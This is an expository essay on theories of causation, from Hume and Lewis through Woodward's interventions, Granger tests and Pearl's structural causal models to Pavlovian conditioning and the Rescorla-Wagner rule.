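Hume's definitions give a much shorter explanation of why causes come first. As Price and Weslake read him, contiguity and regular conjunction hold equally in both directions, and "cause" is just our label for the earlier of the two events. They compare it to the word "royal": we don't need to find a special quality that explains why royal people belong to ruling families, because "royal" just means that they do.

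One objection to Hume's convention is that it makes backward and simultaneous causation contradictory, when their possibility seems to be an open question. Price and Weslake raise a different objection. Suppose you hold a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday, and you haven't heard the result. They ask why it would be absurd to do something today to make your ticket the winner. Hume could answer that the draw is in the past and so can't be an effect of anything you do now. But on his view, this only means that we don't apply the word "effect" to earlier events. If some action today guaranteed a win yesterday, you would take it whether or not the win was called an effect.

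Lewis has a fuller answer, because on his account yesterday's draw would have been the same whatever you did today. Price and Weslake reply that he still has to explain why people making a decision should care about counterfactuals. Their test case is Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A nearly infallible predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that you would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, so Lewis would take both. But people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer than those who take both, and Lewis conceded that he had no argument that should persuade them to do otherwise. The lottery is an easier case, because what you do today normally provides no evidence about yesterday's draw.

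### Two assassins and two stones

Lewis needs chains of dependence because an effect would sometimes have happened even without its cause. In a standard example of what philosophers call preemption, two assassins take aim at a dictator. When the second sees the first pull her trigger, he holds his fire, and her bullet kills the dictator. Her taking aim was a cause of the death. But if she hadn't taken aim, her partner would have fired and the dictator would have died anyway. The death therefore doesn't depend on her taking aim, and anyone who judged by simple counterfactual contrast would wrongly conclude that it wasn't a cause.

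The chain runs through the flight of her bullet. The bullet was in the air only because she took aim. By the time it was in the air, her partner had already held back, so if it had vanished in flight, the dictator would have lived. This second step also relies on the ban on backtracking. Otherwise one could argue that without the bullet she must not have fired, in which case her partner would have. No such chain leads from the partner's taking aim to the death.

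Defining causation by chains of dependence can give results that sound wrong, as the philosopher Ned Hall illustrated with an example. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and walks on unharmed. The ducking depended on the boulder and the walking on depended on the ducking, so by Lewis's definition the boulder caused the hiker to walk on. Lewis accepted this conclusion, and thought it sounds wrong only because boulders generally stop hikers.

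Chains of dependence cannot account for another of Hall's examples. Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle stood. Nothing stops Billy's stone before the bottle breaks, so if Suzy's had vanished at any point in its flight, his would still have shattered the bottle. No event between her throw and the shattering can therefore complete a chain of dependence from one to the other. Lewis called this late preemption, because the successful process cuts off its rival only by finishing first.

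Lewis tried several repairs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in detail. One could treat the slightly later shattering that would have happened without Suzy's throw as a different event. But then, if a man's full stomach slows a fatal poison, eating dinner counts as a cause of his death. In 1986 Lewis proposed comparing Suzy's throw with an identical throw when Billy is absent. The shattering depends on her throw in that case, and since the process is the same in both cases, her throw counts as a cause in both. This gives the right answer by taking the contrast from a similar case, much as Hume would have advised.

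Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, treats it as obvious that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. In his new theory, causation depends on whether changes in when and how the cause happens would change when and how the effect happens. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's hits first. If she had thrown a little sooner, the bottle would have broken sooner, while small changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference. But larger changes would, since Billy could have thrown early enough to hit the bottle first. The theory also counts too many events as causes. If December rain delays a forest fire from January to February, the rain affects when the fire happens, but few people would say that it caused the fire.

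Spectators have no doubt that Suzy's stone broke the bottle, because they see it reach the bottle first. Contiguity and temporal order let them choose between two candidate causes that simple counterfactual contrast does not distinguish. They can use these cues because they already know that a stone breaks a bottle by hitting it.

### Woodward's interventions

The philosopher James Woodward replaces Lewis's closest worlds with experiments, actual or merely possible. X causes Y, on his account, if some intervention on X would change Y in the circumstances in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, sets four conditions on an intervention. For the barometer they come to this:

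1. The intervention alone sets the needle. A hand that grips the needle meets this condition. A hand that merely nudges it doesn't, because the air pressure still helps to move it.
2. The intervention doesn't affect the storm except through the needle. Someone who lowered the needle by lowering the air pressure over the whole district would break this condition.
3. Nothing that affects storms by another route causes the intervention. An experimenter who reads the weather map and sets the needle low when pressure is low breaks this one, even with a perfectly firm grip.
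4. The intervention leaves the other causes of storms as they were. The air pressure must be whatever it would have been if nobody had touched the needle.

In his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*, Woodward states the last condition as statistical independence from those other causes. This also excludes an experimenter who sets the needle low on low-pressure days by coincidence. The person who tosses a coin each morning meets all four conditions, and storms come equally often on heads and on tails, so the needle doesn't cause storms. The conditions don't require a person, so a roof tile that falls and jams the needle could meet them too.

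An intervention plays much the same role as Lewis's small miracle. It disconnects the needle from its usual causes without changing the past, so it rules out backtracking. Woodward suggests that this is why Lewis's odd-looking ranking works as well as it does.

Interventions can also be combined. In Woodward's definition, quoted by Eberhardt, X is a direct cause of Z relative to a chosen set of variables if a possible intervention on X would change Z while other interventions hold every other variable in the set fixed. Suppose that a contraceptive pill raises the risk of blood clots, but also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk too, and that the two effects cancel exactly. Giving women the pill would then leave their overall risk unchanged. It would increase the risk among women whose pregnancy status was held fixed, so the pill is a direct cause of clots relative to these variables.

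The same method deals with the assassins. If we hold fixed that the second assassin doesn't fire, whether the dictator dies depends on whether the first one fires. Geneticists do something similar when a back-up gene takes over from a disabled one. They switch off the back-up and then vary the gene that interests them. For the two stones, we would hold fixed that Billy's stone never touched the bottle. This gives the right verdict, but our reason for holding that fixed comes from having seen how the stones travelled. Woodward says that such methods handle many of the known counterexamples, though not all.

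### The agency theory

Peter Menzies and Huw Price offered a rival account in 1993 that starts from human action. They proposed that an event A causes a distinct event B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. To judge whether a barometer needle causes storms, you ask how likely a storm would be if you freely chose to move the needle. Moving it wouldn't change the probability of a storm, so the needle isn't a cause.

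Price and Weslake favour the view that the difference between cause and effect comes from the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, much as the left and right sides of a street depend on which way one is walking. On this view, causes matter to decisions because the idea of a cause grew out of making decisions, which offers an answer to the puzzle about yesterday's lottery.

Woodward objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that free action isn't enough. People freely carry umbrellas when the sky is dark, and rain often follows, but umbrellas don't cause rain. This choice breaks his third condition. A doctor may freely give patients a useless drug, and they may recover because receiving treatment encourages them, which breaks the second. If Menzies and Price add that the choice must have no such connections with the outcome, that requirement rules out these cases, and whether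 the choice is free becomes irrelevant.

Another difficulty for agency theories is that nobody can move continental plates, yet their movement caused the San Francisco earthquake of 1989. Menzies and Price answered that the plates resemble laboratory models that seismologists can move. Woodward replies that a model may look right and still leave out forces that matter only at full size. The model must resemble the plates in its causes, and an agency theory can't take that for granted. His own account needs only that an intervention would change the outcome, whether or not anyone could carry it out. For example, we can use Newton's theory of gravity to work out whether an intervention on the moon would change the tides.

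In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) accepts that the original theory lacked some things that Woodward was right to stress. But he gives the theory a different aim, that of explaining why creatures like us came to think in causal terms. Read that way, it doesn't really compete with the four conditions, which state when an action reveals a cause.

### The charge of circularity

Both theories seem to define causation in terms of itself, since bringing something about means causing it, and setting a needle means causing it to move. Menzies and Price replied that children learn what it is to bring something about by doing it, before they have any concept of a cause, just as they learn what red looks like by seeing red things. Price now wants only to explain how people came to use causal words, so the circularity isn't a problem for him, because an anthropologist may use causal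 language to describe people who don't have it yet.

Woodward acknowledges in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that an intervention must cause X and satisfy several other conditions, all of them causal. He therefore gives up Lewis's aim of reducing causation to something else. But he denies that this makes his account viciously circular. To test whether the needle causes storms, one must know what moves the experimenter's hand and whether the hand affects the weather by another route. One doesn't need to know already whether the needle causes storms, because if that were necessary, nobody could learn anything from an experiment.

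He adds that his theory isn't trivial, because it disagrees with its rivals. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the failure was a cause on his theory, because intervening to water the plant would have saved it. Theories that require energy or momentum to pass from cause to effect have to deny that the failure was a cause.

In *Taking Control*, Strandin (2020) argues that the interventionist account is viciously circular as a definition of causation. He keeps part of it as a theory of intervention, which explains how people gain causal knowledge by manipulating things. This division seems right, because a circular definition can't teach anyone what causation is, but an experimenter who already has some causal knowledge can use it to get more.

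### Knowing what would have happened

We cannot observe the closest world in which Tuesday's barometer needle stayed up, so a person who believes that the storm would have come anyway must have inferred it from the actual world. On Lewis's theory, this requires knowing the state of the world just before 9:00 and the laws by which it develops. The person supposes that the needle stays up, holds everything else at that time fixed, and works out what would follow. Someone who knows about the low pressure and how it leads to storms will get the right answer, but someone who knows only that storms follow falling needles will probably conclude that the storm would not have come, and can't use the truth condition alone to correct the mistake.

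This reasoning is hard to do without causal beliefs, although in theory it needs only laws and facts. Lewis mentions a troublesome case from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. In the usual version, you decline to bet on a coin, and it then lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. They hold fixed that the coin landed heads, even though this happened after the supposed bet, because they believe that betting doesn't affect how a coin lands. They wouldn't hold it fixed if the person tossing the coin had been a cheat who watched the bets. Lewis wrote that he would like to know why such cases come out differently. The natural explanation is that people use what they already believe about causes to decide which later facts would have stayed the same.

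On Woodward's theory, a learner needs to know less about the weather and more about the experimenter. Someone who sets a barometer's needle by coin toss can find out that needles don't cause storms without knowing about air pressure. But she has to know that the coin isn't connected with the weather, and that her hand affects nothing relevant except the needle. This is also causal knowledge, though most adults already have it. Her result is about needles in general, so to apply it to a particular day, she must assume that day resembled the days of her experiment.

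The four conditions concern how an action comes about, so they can hold without the person acting knowing it, even if that person has no causal beliefs and could not check any of them. A baby who kicks at random and sees a mobile swing above the cot may satisfy all four, since whatever prompts the kick has nothing to do with draughts in the room. The baby could then form a true causal belief without already having any. Strandin likewise argues against the common view that experimenters differ from onlookers only in what they observe, and that it makes no difference who moved what. But if the same baby cries whenever it gets dark, and a parent comes every evening at dusk anyway, the baby might wrongly conclude that crying brings the parent. To find out, the baby would need some evenings on which it stays quiet, or some knowledge of the parent's habits.

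## What can be proved about each kind of data

Economists can't rerun a year with a different interest rate, so they often have only a record of the order in which things happened. In 1969 the economist Clive Granger proposed a test for causes in such records. It relies on temporal priority, the principle that causes come before their effects. If rain in the hills raises a river downstream, past rainfall should help predict the river's level.

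### The Granger test

Past river levels help too, because a river that is high today will probably be high tomorrow. The analyst therefore fits two models. If effects take at most two days, the models are:

1. Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + error
2. Yₜ = a₁Yₜ₋₁ + a₂Yₜ₋₂ + b₁Xₜ₋₁ + b₂Xₜ₋₂ + error

Here Yₜ is the river's level on day t and Xₜ is the rainfall. The analyst estimates the coefficients separately for each model, then checks whether adding rainfall improves the prediction more than expected if b₁ and b₂ were zero. If it does, rainfall "Granger-causes" the river's level. *One Thing Leads to Another* (Butler, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), a review of such methods, adds the condition that rainfall must still improve the prediction when the models also include the past values of every other recorded series.

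Because the test takes account of Y's own past, it is stricter than Hume's definition of a cause. It also answers Reid's objection about day and night. The times of past sunrises are enough to predict the next one. Adding a record of past nights doesn't improve the prediction, so night doesn't Granger-cause day.

### How the test goes wrong

The Granger test measures predictive value, and a good predictor need not be a cause. A barometer's past readings improve storm forecasts, so the barometer passes the test if nobody has recorded the air pressure. *Time, Frequency & Time-Varying Causality Measures in Neuroscience* (2017) notes that when two signals share a driver, one may Granger-cause the other even though manipulating the first would not change the second. Adding the pressure to both models solves the problem only if the pressure record is accurate. If the record contains errors, the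 barometer still adds some information about the true pressure, and so still seems to be a cause.

People who act on forecasts create a similar problem. Shopkeepers in Florida board up their windows a day or so before a hurricane. Hurricanes come irregularly, so past hurricanes are a poor guide to the next one, and plywood sales would improve the prediction. Plywood sales therefore Granger-cause hurricanes. Christmas card sales don't Granger-cause Christmas, because it comes at a fixed interval and can be predicted without them. The distant storm is the common cause of the plywood sales and the hurricane's arrival, since it leads to the forecast that alarms the shopkeepers.

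Infrequent measurement can hide a real cause. If someone sets a light switch at random every minute, and an observer notes the switch and the lamp once a minute, both change between the same two readings. The previous reading of the switch doesn't help predict the lamp, so the test finds no effect. An analyst can allow for effects within a single reading, but then the order of the readings no longer shows whether the switch or the lamp changed first.

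Butler and colleagues also give an example without any hidden cause or measurement problem:

Xₜ = 3.9Xₜ₋₁(1 − Xₜ₋₁)

Yₜ = 3.7Yₜ₋₁(1 − Yₜ₋₁ − 0.2Xₜ₋₁)

X affects Y, and Y never affects X. But two successive values of Y are enough to solve the lower equation for X, and the upper equation then gives the next value of X. According to the review, the test would therefore wrongly report Y as a cause of X. That could happen with the straight-line models above, because they can't reproduce X's curved rule and adding Y may improve their predictions of X. A test that could fit any curve would instead miss X's effect on Y. X's past already predicts X perfectly, and Y's past already reveals X, so neither variable would improve predictions of the other.

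For systems like this, some researchers use convergent cross-mapping to work backwards from effect to cause. If they can reconstruct X from the past of Y, they infer that X has influenced Y. The method is sensitive to noise, and when X drives Y very strongly, its results indicate causation in both directions.

Despite these faults, Granger's idea still competes well with newer methods. In *TCD-Arena*, Stein, Penzel and colleagues (2026) ran ten methods about 30 million times on simulated data that broke the methods' assumptions in 33 ways, including hidden common causes, noisy measurements and missing values. They added up each method's missed links and false links and divided by the number of true links, so a method that reported no links would score 1. At finding which series affects which after some delay, a Granger-style regression had the best (lowest) average score, 0.330. Another method,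 VARLiNGAM, scored nearly the same, 0.334, and plain correlation between delayed series scored 0.453.

One mistake for every three true links is a poor result, especially since the scoring used whichever cut-off for accepting a link best matched the truth. The regression's error nearly doubled, to 0.636, when Stein and colleagues had it look back less far than the true delays, but rose only to 0.358 when it looked back too far. Links within a single time step were harder to find, because temporal order can't show their direction. VARLiNGAM's error was 0.408 when it had to find delayed links and their exact delays, but 0.692 for links within a step.

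Another way to deal with hidden causes is to contrast records from several environments in which unknown interventions have altered some of the links, as *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity* (2025) does. A link that changes between environments while the hidden causes act as before is more likely to be real. The paper's proof covers only linear systems in which the hidden influence stays stable.

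### Structural causal models

Calculating what an intervention would do requires a description of how each variable gets its value. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses structural causal models, which Judea Pearl developed. Such a model consists of background variables with their probabilities, a set of observed variables, and a function for each observed variable that sets its value from background variables and other observed ones.

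In their medical example, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and none of the others do. Doctors give a drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and to 10% of the rest. The model has three lines:

- blood pressure ← resistance, chance
- drug ← blood pressure, chance
- survival ← drug, resistance, chance

Every resistant patient who takes the drug survives, and every other patient who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive.

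In the hospital's records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. The drug always comes before the outcome and has a contingency of 0.42, so it looks beneficial by both tests. To find what would happen if the hospital gave it to everybody, we apply the do-operator, do(drug = yes), which replaces the second line of the model with "drug ← yes" and leaves the other lines unchanged. Only the resistant quarter of patients would survive. Under do(drug = no), the share who survive is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. Treating everyone instead of no one would therefore reduce survival from 40% to 25%.

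The records look so favourable because 74% of the treated patients were resistant, compared with 25% of all patients. Replacing the model's line for the drug cuts the drug's link with blood pressure, and therefore with resistance. Woodward's conditions for an intervention require this same disconnection, which is written here as an operation on a model.

### Why randomisation works

A randomised trial makes this replacement in the real world. The drug is assigned by a random process unconnected to any other variable, instead of by the doctors. Everything else about the patients and the disease works as before. In two groups of 1,000, about 250 patients in each will be resistant, so about 250 treated and 400 untreated patients will survive.

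The general argument is short. Let u stand for everything in a patient's background that matters, and let Y₁(u) be 1 if a patient with that background would survive when treated and 0 otherwise. Then in the trial

P(survive | treated) = Σ P(u | treated) × Y₁(u) = Σ P(u) × Y₁(u) = P(survive | do(treated))

where the sums run over all backgrounds. The middle step holds because random assignment makes a patient's background independent of the treatment. It fails in the hospital's records, where treatment goes mostly to resistant patients. Nobody has to know what the relevant background factors are, or even that resistance exists.

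An onlooker who knows how the doctors choose whom to treat can sometimes work out the drug's effect without the trial. In this model the doctors look only at blood pressure, so among patients with the same blood pressure, chance determines who gets the drug. Among those with high blood pressure, 100% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones survive. Among the rest, the figures are about 2% and 31%. High blood pressure affects 24% of all patients, and weighting the two groups accordingly gives 25% survival with the drug and 40% without it, the same as in the trial. But the onlooker has to know that blood pressure is the only thing linking the doctors' choices to the patients' chances of survival. If the doctors also took into account how ill each patient looked, the same calculation would give a wrong answer, and the onlooker could not detect the error from the figures.

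### What order adds

Suppose that Xenia, Yusuf and Zoe each answer a series of yes-or-no questions. Each says yes half the time. Yusuf's answer matches Xenia's in 90% of cases, and Zoe's matches Yusuf's in 80%. For anyone who knows Yusuf's answer, Xenia's is no further help in predicting Zoe's. Writing X, Y and Z for their answers, three accounts fit:

- X → Y → Z: Yusuf copies Xenia, with some mistakes, and Zoe copies Yusuf.
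- X ← Y ← Z: Yusuf copies Zoe, and Xenia copies Yusuf.
- X ← Y → Z: Xenia and Zoe both copy Yusuf.

All three accounts can produce the same frequencies, however many questions one records. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and *Improving Finite Sample Performance of Causal Discovery by Exploiting Temporal Structure* (2024) uses these three as its example. The accounts give different probabilities under intervention. If someone makes Xenia say yes, Zoe says yes with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 in the first account, while the probability stays at 0.5 in the other two.

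Now suppose that Xenia always answers first, Yusuf second and Zoe last. Zoe can't have influenced Yusuf, and Yusuf can't have influenced Xenia, so only X → Y → Z remains. The order alone couldn't have established this, because three people who ignore each other could also answer in that order. As Bang and Didelez (2023) explain in *Do we become wiser with time?*, knowing the order rules out arrows that point backwards but doesn't show that any forward arrow exists. The pattern of dependence is needed to show which people are linked, and the order then gives the direction of each link.

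Even a rough temporal order can help determine the direction of causal links. In an example with seven variables and seven links, Bang and Didelez can work out the direction of only two links from the independences. Sorting the variables into three periods raises that to six. Two of the four extra links run from one period to the next, so the order fixes their directions. The other two lie within a period, and their directions follow by elimination. For instance, A comes before C and has a link to it, C has a link to D in the same period, and A has no link to D. If D affected C, then A and D would be two separate causes of C, and the data would show a different pattern of independence, so C must affect D.

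These inferences depend on several assumptions:

- Once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything that it doesn't itself affect. This is the Markov condition.
- Every independence in the data comes from the arrangement of causes and not from a coincidence of numbers. This is faithfulness, and it fails for the contraceptive pill whose two effects on blood clots exactly cancel.
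- No hidden factor affects two of the recorded variables. Researchers call this causal sufficiency.

Causal sufficiency is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. Perhaps Yusuf never listened to Xenia, and a friend whispered the same answer to both of them, telling Xenia first. The order and frequencies of their answers could be the same as if Yusuf had listened to her, but making Xenia say yes would not change anyone else's answer.

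But the friend's whispering can't explain the link between Yusuf and Zoe so easily. Suppose the friend whispered to those two, and Yusuf also paid some attention to Xenia. When Yusuf said yes although Xenia had said no, the friend had probably said yes, which would make a yes from Zoe more likely. Xenia's answer would then help to predict Zoe's even once Yusuf's was known, but in the data it doesn't. So, given faithfulness, Yusuf does influence Zoe. The computer scientist Gregory Cooper based a search method on this kind of reasoning in 1997. A record of succession can therefore establish a cause even where hidden common causes are possible, but only if it includes a third, earlier event with the right pattern of independence.

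### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's three levels of causal question (seeing, doing and imagining) can be defined within a structural causal model. The first level contains probabilities of what happens when nobody intervenes, such as P(Y = 1 | X = 1). The second contains probabilities under an intervention, such as P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The third contains probabilities that combine what happens under different interventions in the same case, such as the probability that a patient would recover with a drug but not without it.

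Bareinboim and colleagues proved that a lower level almost never determines the answers at a higher one, a result they call the causal hierarchy theorem. "Almost never" means that if you pick a model at random from all the possible models of a given set of variables, using any smooth distribution, the probability that a lower level determines every answer at a higher level is zero. The theorem covers models with finitely many possible values and no causal loops.

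The result is even stronger for the step from seeing to doing, because the first level never fully determines the second. For any record in which the variables depend on each other, one can construct a model in which a single hidden factor sets every variable directly, with probabilities that reproduce the record exactly. In that model, intervening on one variable has no effect on any other. Knowing when the events happened doesn't exclude the model, since the hidden factor could set one variable early and another late. The faithfulness assumption excludes it in cases like Zoe's. A single prompter could give all three people their answers with the right frequencies, but it would then be a coincidence that Xenia's answers don't help to predict Zoe's once Yusuf's are known.

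A record that shows no dependence is equally inconclusive. Suppose two coins are tossed for each patient, and the patient gets a treatment only if the coins match. Patients whose first coin lands heads recover with or without the treatment. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin lands tails and whose second lands heads, but they never get it because their coins don't match. Half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover, so the contingency is zero. If doctors treated everybody, 75% would recover instead of 50%.

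The step from doing to imagining has exceptions, such as a model in which a switch always controls its lamp. Bareinboim and colleagues show that such models make up a vanishing share of the possible ones, but this doesn't tell us how often people meet them. Switches, locks and taps are all exceptions of this kind, because people build them to work every time.

Causal inference is still possible under the theorem, but anyone who moves up a level must add assumptions, such as a causal graph or faithfulness, that more data of the same kind can't replace. Moving down requires no such assumptions, so someone who knew all the counterfactual probabilities could work out the result of every experiment and the frequencies in every record. Knowing a single counterfactual about a single patient would give very little of this information.

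### A trial with no average effect

Bareinboim and colleagues use a more extreme case than the drug trial in which Alice recovered: half the patients recover with the drug and half recover without it. At least two very different populations fit:

| Kind of patient | Drug affects nobody | Drug cures half and harms half |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 50% | 0% |
| Stays ill either way | 50% | 0% |
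| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |

In both populations, half the patients in each arm of the trial recover. For a woman who took the drug and recovered, the probability that the drug caused her recovery is 0% in the first population and 100% in the second.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived limits on what such a trial leaves open. Let p be the share of patients who recover only if treated, which they call the probability of necessity and sufficiency. These patients all recover in the treated group, so p can't exceed the recovery rate there. They all stay ill in the untreated group, so p can't exceed the share who stay ill there either. And since the difference between the two recovery rates equals p minus the share whom the drug harms, p must be at least as large as that difference. Together:

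max(0, P(recover | do(drug)) − P(recover | do(no drug))) ≤ p ≤ min(P(recover | do(drug)), P(stay ill | do(no drug)))

With 50% recovering in both groups, p lies between 0 and 0.5. The two populations in the table have these extreme values, so the trial alone can't narrow the range. Dividing the limits by the recovery rate of treated patients gives limits of 0 and 1 for the probability that the woman who recovered wouldn't have recovered without the drug. Tian and Pearl call this the probability of necessity.

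If we assume, as in Alice's case, that the drug never harms anyone, then the share p is exactly the difference between the recovery rates, which is zero here, so the drug cured nobody. A causal graph can also narrow the limits, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how to do this when an investigator knows only part of the graph.

Courts face the same problem when they have to decide whether an exposure caused someone's disease. They have often required that the exposure more than double the risk. Tian and Pearl show that, if nothing confounds the comparison, the probability of necessity is at least

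1 − 1/(relative risk)

which is above one half whenever the risk more than doubles. So a claimant who passes the test has proved the case on the balance of probabilities. But this is only a minimum. If an exposure raises the risk by half, the formula gives one third, yet the exposure may have caused every case among the exposed while protecting other people who would have fallen ill without it. A claimant who fails the test may therefore still be right.

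### Combining a trial with observation

Ordinary records can add information to a trial's results, even when a hidden factor makes them useless for estimating a drug's average effect. Tian and Pearl invent a lawsuit over Mr A, who chose to take a painkiller and died. In a trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of every 1,000 without it. From these figures alone, the manufacturer could argue that the drug was probably not to blame, since the formula gives a probability of only 0.125 that it was. Outside the trial, half of the patients chose the drug, and 2 of every 1,000 who took it died, compared with 28 of every 1,000 who didn't.

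The trial implies that 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 people who died without taking it account for all of those deaths. Nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, so it killed Mr A. The explanation in this story is that terminally ill patients avoided the drug. The trial couldn't show this because its patients didn't choose whether to take the drug.

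A small change in the figures would remove this certainty. If 3 users and 27 non-users had died instead, one of the 3 users might have died anyway, and the probability for Mr A would be between two thirds and 1. The argument also assumes that the trial patients came from the same population as the others and that the figures contain no sampling error. With deaths this rare, a real study would need an enormous number of patients to support the argument.

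Tian and Pearl then consider Mr B, who has survived without the drug and wonders whether to start taking it. His risk depends on how many of the 972 people who, like him, didn't take the drug and survived would have died if they had taken it. Neither the 0.2% death rate among users in the records nor the 1.6% death rate with the drug in the trial measures this risk, because neither is specific to that group. At the trial's rate, 32 of the 2,000 people in the records would have died if everyone had taken the drug. Two of those are the users who did die, so the other 30 must be non-users. Up to 28 of the 30 may be the non-users who died anyway. That leaves between 2 and 30 deaths among the 972, a risk of between 0.2% and 3.1%. If the drug never saves a life, all 28 would have died with it too and Mr B's risk is 0.2%, but neither the trial nor the records can show that it never does.

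## Animal conditioning experiments

If a metronome ticks before every meal, a dog soon salivates at the ticking alone. Psychologists call this Pavlovian conditioning, after Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who made it famous. The experimenter controls when the animal gets a cue and an outcome, such as food or a shock, and can vary the delay between them, or how often the outcome comes without the cue, to find out which statistic the animal learns from.

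### Closeness in time

For much of the twentieth century, most learning theorists thought animals learned to connect two events because the events occurred close together in time, a property called contiguity. They had good evidence from experiments such as one in 1948, in which the American psychologist G. Robert Grice trained rats to choose between a black and a white alley for food. Rats that got the food immediately learned quickly. Those that got it after five seconds needed hundreds more trials, and most of those that got it after ten seconds never learned.

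In 1948 B. F. Skinner gave hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed odd habits, such as turning anticlockwise between meals. Skinner thought that each bird had repeated whatever it happened to be doing when the food came, which would be an example of the post hoc fallacy. In 1971 John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag observed pigeons more closely and found that nearly all ended up pecking when food was due, even if they had been doing something else when earlier food arrived. Much of the behaviour therefore probably came from expecting food.

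*Information, certainty, and learning* (Harris and Gallistel, 2026) describes a much larger study by John Gibbon and colleagues, who trained 41 groups of pigeons to expect food after a key lit up. The delay from light to food ranged from 1 to 64 seconds, and the gap between trials from 6 to 768 seconds. Birds with longer delays needed more trials before they began pecking at the key, as contiguity theorists would expect. But lengthening the delay had no effect if the gap between trials grew in proportion, so the effect of contiguity depends on how often food comes.

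### Rescorla's tones, Kamin's light and Garcia's sick rats

In 1968 the American psychologist Robert Rescorla gave four groups of rats the same pairings of tone and shock but varied how often shocks came without the tone. Each two-minute tone brought a 40% chance of a shock, while the chance in a two-minute stretch without the tone was 0%, 10%, 20% or 40%, depending on the group. The rats were used to pressing a lever for food, which frightened rats stop doing. Rats that got shocks only during the tone almost stopped pressing when they heard it. Rats with a 40% chance either way pressed almost as usual, although they had received just as many shocks during the tone. Another group, with a 10% chance during the tone and none outside it, feared the tone more than the 40%–40% group did, despite having a quarter as many pairings.

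A rat does not learn to fear a tone just because a shock follows it. The fear depended on contingency (ΔP), which is the probability of shock when the tone is present minus the probability when it is absent. ΔP was zero for the rats that ignored the tone.

Leon Kamin's blocking experiment, published around the same time, showed that learning also depends on what an animal already knows. Kamin measured fear by dividing the number of lever presses during the cue by the total during the cue and an equal period before it. A score of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing. One group had 16 trials in which a noise preceded a shock, then 8 in which noise and light together preceded it. When Kamin tested the light alone, these rats scored 0.45, while rats that had only the 8 trials with noise and light scored 0.05. Both groups had seen the light precede the shock eight times,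 but only the second had learned to fear it.

The rats in the first group had no evidence that the light made a difference, since shocks had followed the noise just as reliably without it. They also had no evidence that the light was harmless, because they had never seen it without the noise. A careful experimenter would have suspended judgement, but the rats behaved much as if they had never seen the light paired with a shock.

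John Garcia's experiments contradicted the assumption that the interval between the two events has to be short. In 1966 Garcia, Frank Ervin and Robert Koelling gave rats sweetened water and later injected them with a drug that made them ill. The rats afterwards avoided the sweet taste, even when the injection came an hour or more after the drink. Other researchers soon extended the delay to many hours, and in 1973 Frank Etscorn and Ronald Stephens reported aversions with a delay of 24 hours.

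The kind of cue mattered too. Garcia and Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off a flash and a click at each lick. Rats that they later made ill avoided the flavour but not the flash and click, and rats that they shocked did the reverse. Each group had the same cues in the same order, so neither contiguity nor contingency can explain the difference. Rats seem to start with a bias towards attributing sickness to food and pain to sights or sounds. This bias is usually right in the wild, and it lets the animal learn in many fewer trials.

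### The Rescorla–Wagner rule

Contingency is awkward to compute, since an animal would have to count outcomes both with and without every cue. In 1972 Rescorla and Allan Wagner showed that it could get nearly the same answer by correcting its predictions as it goes. After each trial, every cue that was present changes in strength by

ΔVᵢ = αᵢβ(λ − ΣV)

Here Vᵢ is the strength of cue i, and ΣV is the combined strength of all the cues present, which is the animal's prediction. λ represents the actual outcome, and is zero if nothing happened and larger for a stronger shock. The rates α and β depend on how noticeable the cue and the outcome are. The difference in brackets is the prediction error.

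This explains blocking. After 16 trials the noise predicts the shock almost fully, so the error is close to zero when the light appears, and the light gains almost no associative strength. A stronger shock in the second phase should leave some error, so rats should then learn about the light. Kamin had found that they did.

The rule explains Rescorla's result only if we also assume that the cage is a cue that is always present. Suppose shocks come in every stretch of time, with or without the tone. Let λ be 1 and αβ be 0.5 for both cues.

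| Stretch | Prediction | Error | Cage afterwards | Tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and shock | 0 | +1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shock alone | 0.50 | +0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Tone and shock | 1.25 | −0.25 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Shock alone | 0.63 | +0.38 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Tone and shock | 1.19 | −0.19 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

At first the tone gains associative strength only because a shock followed it. Then the cage also comes to predict shocks. Together the two predict more than one shock, so the tone loses a quarter of its strength each time it sounds. If no shocks came between the tones, the tone's strength would instead rise from 0.50 to 0.63 and then 0.72, and the cage's would fall.

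When shocks occur only some of the time, learning settles where the average error is zero. At that point, the cage's strength equals the chance of a shock without the tone, and the combined strength of the cage and the tone equals the chance of a shock with it. The tone's own strength is the difference, ΔP, provided that the animal learns equally fast from shocks and from their absence. For Rescorla's 40%–10% group, ΔP is 0.3. The animal reaches this value by learning only from which events follow which, without counting them.

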